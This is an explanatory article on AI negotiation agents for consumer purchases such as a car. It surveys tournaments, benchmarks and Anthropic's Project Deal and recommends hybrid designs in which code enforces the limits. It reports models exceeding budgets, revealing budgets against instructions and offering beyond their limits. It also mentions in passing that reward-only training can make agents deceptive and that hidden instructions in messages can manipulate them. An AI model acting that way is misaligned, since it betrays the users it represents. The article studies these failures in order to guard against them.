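In *Parallelism or Concession?*, Xu and Zhu (2026) study an online platform that has taken a customer's order and has time for only one round of bargaining to find a seller. The platform chooses how many sellers to contact and sets one price cap for all of them. Xu and Zhu prove that, under fairly mild conditions, contacting more sellers never raises the best cap. In one of their simulated markets, a platform dealing with a single seller should set its cap about 4% above the average seller's lowest acceptable price. With 20 sellers available, it should contact 13 and set the cap 35% below that average. Each seller then has a 16% chance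 of accepting, which gives the platform a 90% chance that at least one will.

The best number of sellers to contact is 13 rather than 20 because each contact has a cost, and another seller helps only if all the others refuse. Xu and Zhu also note that if a buyer could retry immediately at almost no cost, bargaining with sellers one at a time would work at least as well as bargaining with several at once.

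Contacting many sellers helps much less when they tend to refuse together. In a similar market with strongly correlated sellers, a plan that treated them as independent earned 0.042 on a scale where the average seller's limit is 1, compared with 0.519 when they were independent. A plan that accounted for the correlation contacted 4 sellers instead of 14, offered each of them more, and earned 0.169. Car dealers in one town face the same local demand, so ten of them may provide less protection than ten independent sellers would.

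### Two acceptances and expired offers

If the agent sends four binding offers at once, it has a 33% chance of committing the buyer to at least two cars. In the independent market with 14 sellers, Xu and Zhu's buyer got more than one acceptance on 65% of its orders.

Negotiation protocols deal with this in two main ways. About a third of those in the survey by Florijn and colleagues require the agent to confirm a deal after the other side accepts it, and about 40% allow a party to cancel a deal, often for a fee. The agent has to include that fee when it compares offers. If the buyer has a deal at 9,200 dollars that costs 100 dollars to cancel, switching saves money only if another dealer goes below 9,100.

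A real dealer's software may not support either method. In that case, the agent can keep only one binding offer open at a time and ask the other dealers for quotes. Xu and Zhu recommend enforcing this with a program outside the language model that blocks any price above the cap and allows at most one binding purchase. They still include a cost for duplicate acceptances, because a seller may complete a sale before the buyer's cancellation arrives.

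An alternative can also disappear while the agent is bargaining. Suppose dealer B has quoted 9,300 dollars until Friday, and the agent is still bargaining with A on Saturday. If there is a 60% chance that B will renew the quote, and another car is still available at 9,600, the agent's walk-away price with A is 9,420, the expected price of its alternatives. An agent that still uses 9,300 could refuse a good offer of 9,350.

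### Several opponents in sequence: ANL 2025

In the 2025 Automated Negotiation League (ANL), one agent, the centre, bargained with several others, called edge agents, one at a time. The value of each deal to the centre could depend on its other deals. According to the survey by Florijn and colleagues, nobody had previously studied sequential negotiations of this kind.

*The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the scenarios. In Job Hunt, the centre negotiates salary and office days with several employers, and its final utility is that of its best deal. A consumer who negotiates with several dealers to buy one car is in a similar position. In Target Quantity, a buyer wants a certain number of items, such as 10, and its utility falls gradually as the total moves away from that number. With a target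 of 10, buying five more items brings a buyer who has five to the target but lowers the utility of a buyer who already has 10.

Seventeen teams entered, and 12 reached the final. Two tied for first place:

| Agent | Score as centre | Score as edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

The final score is the average of the other two. A centre agent in Job Hunt can try several opponents and keep the best result, while each edge agent gets only one negotiation. This may explain part of the gap, but the two roles had different utility functions, so the scores don't show how the agents divided the gains. A consumer's agent negotiating with several sellers is in the centre's position, where SAC Agent did slightly better than RUFL.

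RUFL built a tree of possible future deals, limited to a fixed depth to save time, and estimated the expected utility of each branch. SAC Agent, named after the Soft Actor-Critic method of reinforcement learning, conceded on a time-dependent schedule and used a trained model to set the rate.

They also valued later deals differently. Aydoğan and colleagues describe three approaches, which would give the car buyer these limits with dealer A:

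| Approach | What the agent assumes about later deals | Walk-away price with dealer A |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | There won't be any | 9,600 |
| Contingent | Each has some probability | 9,400 |
| Optimistic | They will go exactly as planned | 9,200 |

If A's final price is 9,500, the pessimistic agent accepts, although the buyer would pay 100 dollars less on average by refusing. If A's final price is 9,300, the optimistic agent refuses, and the buyer pays 100 dollars more on average.

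RUFL was contingent and SAC Agent was pessimistic. Aydoğan and colleagues say that ignoring later deals limits an agent's performance, but two of the top three agents ignored them. Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. With five sellers who could each supply up to ten items, there are already 161,051 combinations of quantities, and many teams ran into memory problems. A car buyer needs only one deal, so the calculation is much easier.

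The ranking may not be very stable, either. In ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025), UFunAtAgent had the eleventh-highest qualifying score of the 12 finalists but came third in the final.

The year's other main league had agents run a simulated factory by negotiating with several suppliers or customers at once. For the second year in a row, its winners relied on simple rules suited to the setting instead of complex models of their opponents.

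### Nine designs in one freight market

Competitions like the ANL test agents in separate negotiations. In the November 2026 freight tournament, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues instead had nine rival designs bargain simultaneously. With all nine present on each side, every buyer of transport bargained with every seller, so 81 negotiations ran at once.

The Gale-Shapley algorithm then turned the agreed prices into final matches. Each buyer applied to the cheapest seller it had a deal with. A seller with several applicants kept the one paying the most, and the others moved on to their next-cheapest deal. Unmatched agents scored zero. An agent could therefore agree to many deals without risking having to honour more than one, which a car buyer usually can't do.

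The researchers ran 400 rounds of this balanced market. They also made sellers or buyers scarce by leaving two of the nine designs out of one side, with 12 rounds for each of the 36 possible pairs. The table gives the sellers' average earnings in dollars above the route's reference price, followed by the share of rounds in which they found a match.

| Seller's design | Balanced market | Sellers scarce | Buyers scarce |
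|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator with a learned acceptance rule (ML2) | 99 (79%) | 112 (84%) | 65 (62%) |
| Reinforcement learning, trained in isolation (RL) | 90 (62%) | 142 (84%) | 41 (16%) |
| Expected-utility program that extrapolates the other side's offers (OPT2) | 84 (80%) | 114 (91%) | 64 (69%) |
| Expected-utility program using only the last offer (OPT) | 80 (79%) | 79 (87%) | 75 (76%) |
| Search over the other side's possible limits (IS) | 71 (69%) | 115 (82%) | 31 (23%) |
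| Imitator with the square-root acceptance rule (ML) | 46 (89%) | 61 (94%) | 60 (86%) |
| Reinforcement learning, trained against rivals (RL2) | 29 (92%) | 36 (93%) | 36 (92%) |
| Fixed schedule with the square-root acceptance rule (RV) | −22 (92%) | 0 (93%) | −40 (89%) |
| Fixed schedule (R) | −46 (93%) | −19 (93%) | −62 (94%) |

No design was best in every market. The designs that most often found a match earned the least, because a seller could nearly always find a buyer by charging too little.

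The RL policy described earlier was rewarded for the price of any deal it closed, and because it trained without competitors, it had never lost a customer to a cheaper rival. When sellers were scarce, it earned significantly more than all eight other policies. When buyers were scarce, its match rate fell from 62% to 16%, but its few deals were so profitable that it still earned slightly more on average than RL2. A consumer who needs a car, however, would care more about being left without one.

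RL2 had trained against one or two rivals, losing points whenever it failed to reach a deal or a rival took its customer. Its match rate stayed above 90%, but the training may not be the reason, since R and RV were almost as steady without any. Its weakness was the fixed input described earlier. The researchers kept that input at the same neutral value in the tournament, so RL2 bargained as if its outside option never changed.

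The buyers' results are more relevant to consumers, and they varied much less between designs. In the balanced market, eight designs averaged between 1,039 and 1,125 dollars of profit, while RL2 averaged 788. When buyers were scarce, the eight averaged between 1,110 and 1,241 dollars, and RL2 averaged 777. The only significant differences in either market were between RL2 and the other eight.

When sellers were scarce, all nine buyers averaged between 779 and 892 dollars, with no significant differences. RL2 came fifth. It found a match 81% of the time, compared with 63% to 71% for the others, which made up for the high prices it paid. RL's match rate fell to 63%, but most of its rivals' rates fell nearly as far, so it had no special problem as a buyer.

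### Language models in the same market

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model played 40 rounds in each role in a smaller market, against three rivals on its own side: R, OPT2 and ML2. Its prompt gave its exact limits and the history of the negotiation. These are the results for buyers:

| Buyer | Found a match | Average profit |
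|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 1,264 |
| R | 100% | 1,163 |
| OPT2 | 100% | 1,149 |
| ML2 | 99% | 1,118 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 100% | 585 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 549 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 97% | 463 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 407 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 95% | 380 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 3% | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 3 |

OPT2 and ML2 were the two strongest engines in this test. Comparing each of nine language models with both engines in both roles gives 36 comparisons. The models did significantly worse in 32 of these, and the other four were inconclusive. Against R, they lost ten comparisons and won four, and another four were inconclusive. All four wins came as sellers, a role in which R lost money on average. Two of those wins went to models that often failed to find a match, so they beat R mostly by scoring zero.

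Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any buyer, but its lead over the three engines wasn't significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B failed because it ran out of time on nearly every call. The three largest models didn't fit in the workstation's graphics memory, which slowed them down.

These were small or medium-sized models running locally, each with a single prompt, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on consumer transactions such as online shopping and apartment rentals. Adding more buyers or sellers lowered the average score from 36.4 to 30.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 lost only 1.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.7, while one open-weight model lost 11.5. But the score rewards deals that are good for both sides, so it doesn't show how much the buyers saved. The test also had no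 rule-based rivals like OPT2.

The synthetic freight prices may have masked differences between buyers. A freight buyer's profit depended heavily on the random gap between what its goods cost and what they sold for, while sellers' asking prices could vary by only 15% of the route's reference price, or about 285 dollars on an average route. With that much noise, an improvement in bargaining could be hard to detect even if it would be useful to a car buyer, whose whole result is the negotiated price.

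Consumers also care about more than price. The matching procedure treated cheaper carriers as better, but a cheaper used car may have a worse engine, so the tournament can't show which design would save a car buyer the most. All four researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, which they disclose as a possible conflict of interest.

### When to leave

The agent's walk-away price with a seller should equal what the buyer would pay on average if they couldn't buy from that seller. Before each reply, the agent should update this price to account for other sellers' latest offers, the chance that each offer is still available, and any cancellation fees. It should accept a higher price only if the user has chosen to pay extra for certainty.

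The agent should leave when another round is likely to cost more than it saves, not just because the price is above its limit. At *t* = 0.3, the steady dealer asks for 9,640 dollars, but it will reach the 9,400 limit at *t* = 0.5. Suppose instead that A has repeated 9,640 several times, and the agent estimates a 10% chance that A will drop to 9,200. The expected gain from waiting is about 20 dollars relative to the limit. If there is also a 20% chance that B sells its car in the meantime, the expected loss is about 40 dollars, so the agent should leave A and finish with B.

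The clearest sign of a mistake is paying more than an available alternative would have cost, such as paying A 9,500 while holding a firm offer of 9,300 from B for an equally good car. The user can also check the agent's log. If B's offers changed several times but the agent never changed its limit with A, it is probably relying on an old offer from B.

Walking away too often is harder to detect. An agent that correctly refuses A's final price of 9,500 will still pay 9,600 half the time, so one bad result is weak evidence of a mistake. But if users pay more elsewhere, on average, than the prices their agents refused, the agents are overestimating their alternatives.

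The share of negotiations that end in a deal can reveal extreme cases. In *TERMS-Bench*, GPT-4o-mini reached a deal in only 52% of the negotiations where one was possible, while the other 12 models each did so at least 95% of the time. When no acceptable deal existed, 12 of the 13 models never agreed to a deal, and the other did so in 0.17% of cases. GLM-5.1 never agreed to a deal in these cases, but it sometimes made offers beyond its own limit, which a different seller might have accepted. An agent that never accepts a bad deal is also flawed if it keeps haggling after both sides have stopped making concessions.

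*TERMS-Bench* kept each agent's outside option fixed, so a model could pass the test and still keep refusing seller A's offer of 9,500 dollars after someone else had bought seller B's car.

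## How language models bargain and where they go wrong

When a language model bargains from a short instruction, such as "Try to get the car under 9,000 dollars, and never pay more than 9,600," it decides anew in each reply what to offer or accept, so nobody can inspect its strategy in advance.

More detailed instructions give only limited help. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) had a model bargain for a freight broker, a company that buys transport from carriers. They instructed it to open near the minimum price, concede gradually, concede faster near the deadline and never exceed the maximum. That resembles a Boulware schedule, but "gradually" could mean 20 dollars a round or 200. The model also lowered its previous bid an average of 2.64 times per negotiation, though the prompt had no rule against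 this and the broker's target price changed partway through. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered 480 dollars, dropped to 475 and then 450, and agreed after returning to 480.

Free text can also leave it unclear whether the two sides have a deal. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 free-text negotiations between copies of a small Llama model, and their software recorded three failures. The transcripts showed that two of the three had ended in agreement. In one of those two, the agents had settled on the terms but never used the word "ACCEPT", which the software needed to detect a deal. In the third negotiation, an agent had made a new proposal and accepted it in the same message. If a car buyer's agent missed an agreement, it might go on to buy a second car.

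### A hundred products and nine models

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied purchases in which language models negotiate for both the consumer and the shop. They used 100 products and nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and gave each pair of agents up to 30 rounds. The buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from above the list price to below the seller's cost, so in some negotiations the right result was no deal.

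Switching the seller's model changed the average discount from the list price by up to 14.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for switching the buyer's model. One likely reason is that bargaining starts from the list price, so the result depends on how readily the seller's agent, which the consumer doesn't control, lowers the price.

The table shows the results when a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with weaker ones. The last column compares the amount paid with the amount paid when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides.

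| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

Weaker models paid roughly 2% more as buyers. GPT-3.5 got half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 did, so on a car listed at $10,000, GPT-3.5 would pay about $9,700 and DeepSeek-R1 about $9,390.

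Zhu and colleagues also found four ways in which the buyers' agents failed their users.

Buyer agents accepted prices above their budget at rates from 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Better bargainers weren't always safer, since o3 and o4-mini went over budget about 3% of the time. Agents overspent only when the budget was below the list price, so the users at risk were those with less to spend.

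Four of the weaker models sometimes paid more than the list price when they had a large budget. Often the seller had asked early in the negotiation how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer had answered, although it had been instructed not to reveal its budget unless strictly necessary. The seller then asked for a price near that figure.

Some negotiations deadlocked because the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had given its final one, until the rounds ran out. This was most common among weak buyer agents with low budgets. Often no deal was possible within those budgets, but the users still lost time, and someone buying a car could miss out on another one while the agent kept negotiating.

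**Settling early.** Buyers with a generous budget tended to accept the first price within it. The average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points across budgets. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the list price needs a discount to stay within it. But that can't explain why some buyers paid more than the list price.

### Newer models

All nine of those models are now out of date. *TERMS-Bench* examines some of the same questions with models from the first half of 2026, though these also have successors. Each model bargained 1,800 times, half as a buyer and half as a seller, against a simulated opponent whose decisions followed fixed formulas.

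Newer models rarely break the rules. Seven of the 13 never made an invalid move or an offer beyond their own limit, and the worst did so in about 2% of negotiations. The models differ much more in how good their deals are. The table shows the average share each agent won of the gap between the two sides' limits when a deal was possible, counting failed negotiations as zero. It also includes two simple rule-based agents, which moved a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer.

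| Agent | Share won | Equivalent saving on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 555 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.660 | 528 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 485 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.531 | 425 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 418 |
| Coded rule, 30% per offer | 0.387 | 310 |
| Coded rule, 10% per offer | 0.290 | 232 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 151 |

Doubao reached a deal in 99.9% of these negotiations, more than any other model, but it compromised quickly and won much less than Claude Opus 4.6. That looks like a milder form of early settlement.

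All 13 models also did worse when the simulated opponent's messages gave real clues in their tone about whether the opponent was conciliatory or aggressive than when they gave almost none. The difference was between 0.009 and 0.063, or up to 50 dollars on the car. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. The wording never changed what the opponent would accept, so an agent that ignored tone would have avoided this loss.

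Better information about the opponent didn't help much either. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1% of the gap between its results and those of the best possible strategy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports a similar problem in negotiations over several terms. Its agents worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but often made concessions without asking for anything valuable in return. The final deals depended heavily on the opening offers.

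### How models open and concede

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in a negotiation over a house. The asking price was $240,000. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would take as little as $225,000, but neither could see the other's limit. Each model bargained against itself 100 times.

To describe how each side conceded, they fitted a curve to its offers:

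offer = d + b × tanh(a × turn − c)

The tanh function is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The parameter *d* is the price around which the offers centre, *b* is half the total distance the bargainer moves, *a* is how abruptly it moves, and *c* shifts the steep part earlier or later. Unlike the standard time-dependent formula, this curve can describe someone who holds firm, concedes and then holds firm again. Shah and colleagues used *a* to calculate how much of the negotiation the steep part takes up.

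| Buyer | Centre of offers | Median deal | Share of turns in the steep part |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 230,500 | 230,000 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 225,000 | 228,500 | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 225,000 | 78% |
| o4-mini | 225,000 | 226,300 | 89% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225,000 | 225,000 | 99% |

People made most of their concessions in a short burst, while GPT-4.1-mini spread its concessions over almost the whole negotiation. Steady concessions are easier for a dealer's agent to predict from earlier ones. But the negotiations lasted only five or six turns, so these patterns are rough estimates.

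As buyers, the models stuck to the seller's limit of 225,000, which was the best price they could get. Shah and colleagues still treat these low offers as a failure, because the buyers didn't work out where a deal was likely. The same models were weak as sellers, often revealing their own limit early. A firm's agent that kept its limit secret might not have sold for so little, so these results don't show that the models would do well for a consumer.

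The models' response to bargaining power is more worrying. Shah and colleagues changed the prompts to give the buyer either a good alternative and plenty of time or a poor alternative and little time. These are the median prices when the agents also had information about the house and its neighbourhood:

| Model | Buyer in a strong position | Buyer in a weak position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 230,000 | 233,800 |
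| GPT-4.1-nano | 235,000 | 235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 225,000 |
| o4-mini | 235,000 | 233,800 |

A buyer with a better alternative should pay less, but only GPT-4.1-mini did. If the car buyer's agent behaved like GPT-4.1-nano, finding the other car for 9,200 dollars instead of 9,600 might not change what it paid this dealer. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, and the wide differences between models in *TERMS-Bench* suggest that better models do negotiate better.

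### Comparing models with an ideal bargainer

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a negotiation in which it is possible to calculate what fully rational agents would do. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two bargain over a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and each round of delay reduces the value of both sides' profits.

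The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side updates its beliefs about the other based on the other's moves. For example, a buyer with low demand can prove it by asking for a quantity that a buyer with high demand wouldn't want.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table covers the main experiment, in which each model bargained with itself. The joint profit column shows how much of the maximum joint profit the deals achieved, and the next column shows what remained after the cost of delay. The last column counts deals that lost money for at least one side, which both agents were instructed in the prompt to refuse.

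| Models | Reached a deal | Rounds | Joint profit | After delay | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship, such as GPT-5.2 | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier, such as GPT-5-mini | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline, such as GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | – |

The models found good deals, but slowly. Delay alone took away between 21% and 34% of the possible profit, depending on how impatient the two sides were. The penalty for delay was steep, since even the most patient agents lost a tenth of the deal's value each round. Two programs can complete a round in seconds, so a car buyer would rarely lose that much by waiting.

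The loss-making deals matter more to a consumer. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a loss-making deal in 36% of its negotiations, even though it broke its budget least often in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and never broke its limit in *TERMS-Bench*. This is probably because those two tests only required the model to compare one price with another, while here the buyer had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand. Of the 138 errors that Liang and Xu classified, 109 were buyers paying more than their expected revenue. A car deal with a warranty and a delivery date also requires a calculation before the agent can tell whether it beats the alternative, so a model that reliably obeys a price cap may still accept a bad package.

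The models also responded too weakly to their bargaining position, which helps users in a weak position but hurts those in a strong one. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share of the profit was about 13%, but the models got 40% as buyers. When the buyer was much more patient, its equilibrium share was 91%, but the models got only 71%.

Testing a model against a copy of itself can give a misleading picture of how well it bargains. As a buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 91% of the profit when the seller was also Qwen3-Max, but only about 60% when the seller was GPT-5.2 or Gemini-3-Pro. The 91% was largely due to the seller being a weak bargainer. This could also be why houses sold cheaply in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

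Liang and Xu also removed the free text, leaving only numerical offers. The agreement rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and joint profit from 95.4% to 92.8%. Messages therefore seem to help a little, which is a reason to let agents exchange them even if software handles the numbers.

### Giving the numbers to code

The usual remedy is to have ordinary code hold the walk-away value, calculate the offers and test whether to accept, while a language model reads the dealer's messages and writes the replies. He He, Derek Chen and colleagues at Stanford used a similar division in 2018, when they built a negotiator with three parts. One turned each incoming message into a simple code such as "propose, price = 50", another chose the next move, and the last put that move into words. Nguyen and colleagues explain that this design led to more agreements than training a single network to do everything,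 and avoided the degenerate behaviour that such training can cause.

*FishBargain* (2025) applies a similar design to sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A planner chooses an action, such as making a counteroffer. Code then draws a price at random from a range based on the buyer's last offer and the seller's lowest price, and a language model writes the message. This keeps the price within bounds, but it may not be a good price because it is chosen at random.

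For the car, suppose the dealer writes, "I can do 8,950 with delivery this week, and a two-year warranty is another 300." The buyer's agent could respond as follows:

1. The language model turns the message into two packages: 8,950 dollars without a warranty and 9,250 with one, both with delivery this week.
2. Code scores them with the buyer's utility function. The first is worth 0.415 and the second 0.625.
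3. Code compares the better package with the reservation value and the acceptance condition, then decides whether to accept, make a counteroffer or leave.
4. The language model writes the reply, and code checks that its figures match the decision before sending it.

A model told to get the car "under 9,000" might well have taken the cheaper package, even though the warranty costs only 300 dollars and is worth 1,000 to the buyer.

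The evidence is strongest for enforcing the limit in code. In Liu's test of agents with a mandate, a coded check removed nearly all of one model's unauthorised agreements. Liang and Xu consider such checks essential for weak models but think prompts are enough for the strongest ones. But when Qwen3-Max sold to the other two companies' flagship models, one side lost money in three of the 480 deals. A coded check adds almost no overhead, so there is little reason to leave it out.

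It is less clear that code should also choose the prices. Nguyen and colleagues compared GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, with a time-dependent formula that sets its own β:

β = 3 / (the agent's price range as a percentage of its opening offer)

The car buyer's range of 1,600 dollars is 20% of the opening offer of 8,000 dollars, so β would be 0.15 and the agent would concede little until late in the negotiation. If the range were only 2% of the opening offer, β would be 1.5 and the agent would concede early because it would have little to gain by waiting.

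The formula also handles changes in the target price. Suppose the car buyer's agent follows a linear schedule and has just offered 8,800 dollars at *t* = 0.5 when the other car's price falls to 9,000. A new schedule ending at 9,000 would give 8,600 at the next step, less than the agent has already offered. Nguyen and colleagues' method instead finds the point on the new schedule where the offer is 8,800 and continues from there. The agent therefore repeats 8,800 and then offers 8,900.

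Both brokers negotiated with the same five types of scripted carrier. Savings range from 0 at the broker's maximum price to 1 at its minimum. The third row is the product of the first two.

| Result | Formula | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in a deal | 64.4% | 69.6% |
| Average saving per deal | 0.690 | 0.642 |
| Average saving, counting failures as zero | 0.444 | 0.447 |
| Offers lowered, per negotiation | 0 | 2.64 |

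The formula got better prices, but the two did equally well once failed negotiations were counted. The model did better against stubborn carriers. It closed 33% of negotiations with the toughest type, while the formula closed 4%. This may be because the formula never offered more than its target, which started halfway up its range, while the model could offer up to the maximum. In a larger test without language models, a fixed Boulware schedule averaged 0.477 on the same measure, and the new formula averaged 0.449. The formula's real advantages were that it never went back on an offer, cost almost nothing to run and couldn't be manipulated by instructions hidden in a carrier's message.

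The formula's messages came from templates, so this wasn't a test of a complete hybrid. The language model was also fairly small. de Avila-Armenta and colleagues likewise found that coded programs usually beat small and medium-sized models in their freight market. But in *TERMS-Bench*, the best models won nearly twice as much as the better of the two coded rules in the table. Those rules were very simple and didn't adapt to the opponent, so a good coded strategy might have done much better. None of these experiments compares a leading 2026 model with the same model when code chooses its prices, which is the comparison a designer would most want to see.

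Albayaydh and Zhao tested a lighter form of control, in which the models chose their own offers but had to send them in a fixed format. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Each agent valued one good twice as much as the other, and they preferred different goods. Joint value is highest when each agent gets all of the good it prefers, and splitting both goods evenly achieves 75% of that maximum. When the models negotiated in free text, their deals averaged about 75% of the maximum for one Llama model and 76% for a larger one. With the fixed format, every negotiation ended in a deal, and the larger model's average rose to 84%. Adding software that rejected invalid messages made results more consistent but changed the averages little.

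Training is another possible remedy. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) argues that a model's own strategic reasoning limits what better prompts and added modules can achieve. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters was rewarded for the money it made in practice negotiations. It then made more than twice as much as far larger models, including GPT-5.4. A trained model could therefore replace the coded schedule, but it would still need a coded limit and probably a check on its honesty, since rewarding an agent only for money can make it more deceptive.

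For now, a sensible design keeps the consumer's limit, the utility function and the final acceptance test in code. A strong model could suggest each price, as long as code rejects any price above what the schedule currently allows. With a weaker model, the schedule should set each price.

### Checks that would catch these failures

| Failure | Check | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the limit or accepting a bad package | Recalculate the deal's utility and refuse it if it is below the reservation value | Refuse 9,700 without a warranty |
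| Paying more than the list price | Store the advertised price and refuse to exceed it on the same terms | Refuse 10,100, even if the buyer has 14,000 in the bank |
| Deadlock | Count the rounds in which neither side has moved, then make a final offer and leave | Leave after the dealer repeats 9,700 three times |
| Settling early | Base acceptance on the next planned offer or the value of continuing, never on the budget | Refuse 9,520 at *t* = 0.4 |
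| Going back on an offer | Compare each new offer with the last one | Block 8,600 after offering 8,800 |
| Missing or imagining an agreement | Require an acceptance that repeats the exact terms | Confirm "9,250 with a two-year warranty, delivered this week" |

The deadlock check should count unchanged rounds only when the agent has reason to think the dealer has finished conceding, or when waiting risks losing the other car. A Boulware dealer may hardly move until the deadline, so an agent that left after three unchanged offers would miss the late price cuts.

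These checks work on numbers, so they won't stop the model from revealing the buyer's position in words. A reply such as "we have a little room above 9,000" would pass them because it contains no invalid offer, which is another reason to keep the limit out of the part of the agent that writes messages. The model that reads the dealer's messages can still misread them, for example by recording the 300-dollar warranty as free. Repeating the full terms before accepting gives the dealer's agent a chance to correct such a mistake.

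## Whether a better model or better instructions get the user a better deal

A car buyer who wants a better negotiating agent could pay for a stronger model or write better instructions. Simulated purchases show gaps between models, but nobody in those tests owned or wanted the goods. In Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 and published in April 2026, agents traded people's real belongings. The choice of model affected prices, but instructions to bargain hard had no clear effect. In an MIT competition where every agent used the same model, different instructions led to very different results.

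### A market among colleagues

Sixty-nine Anthropic employees took part, each with 100 dollars to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should bargain. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then traded on Slack in ordinary language, and nobody could step in once trading began.

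Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. In the one real market, which was all-Opus, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then met to exchange the goods.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. To measure the effect on price, Anthropic compared sales of the same item across all four markets. Sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given that the median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

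The estimates are rough. Anthropic's p-value for the buyer's saving implies a 95% confidence interval of about $0.50 to $4.40. Anthropic also notes that the completed deals weren't a random sample, so the figures may overstate Opus's effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The percentages also don't carry over to a car. Twelve percent of 10,000 dollars is 1,200 dollars, but the car buyer and the dealer have only 800 dollars to divide between them. Second-hand household goods have no list price, which probably leaves more room for a good bargainer.

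### A worse deal that felt the same

Before revealing which of the four markets was real, Anthropic asked participants to assess their results from all four. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

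Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this, because participants ranked everything their agents had bought and sold. Someone could reasonably prefer the Haiku results because they included a better lamp. With only 28 people, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are more convincing, since they concern individual deals.

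People understandably missed the difference, because a buyer sees the price paid but not the other prices the seller would have accepted. The conceder described earlier buys the car from the steady dealer for 9,393 dollars, which is 607 below the list price and 207 below the price of the other car, so the buyer has good reason to be pleased. But the Boulware agent buys the same car from the same dealer for 8,920 dollars.

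### Telling the agent to be tough

One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," while another wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

The aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more on average, and the aggressive sellers' items were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, but neither difference was significant. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant.

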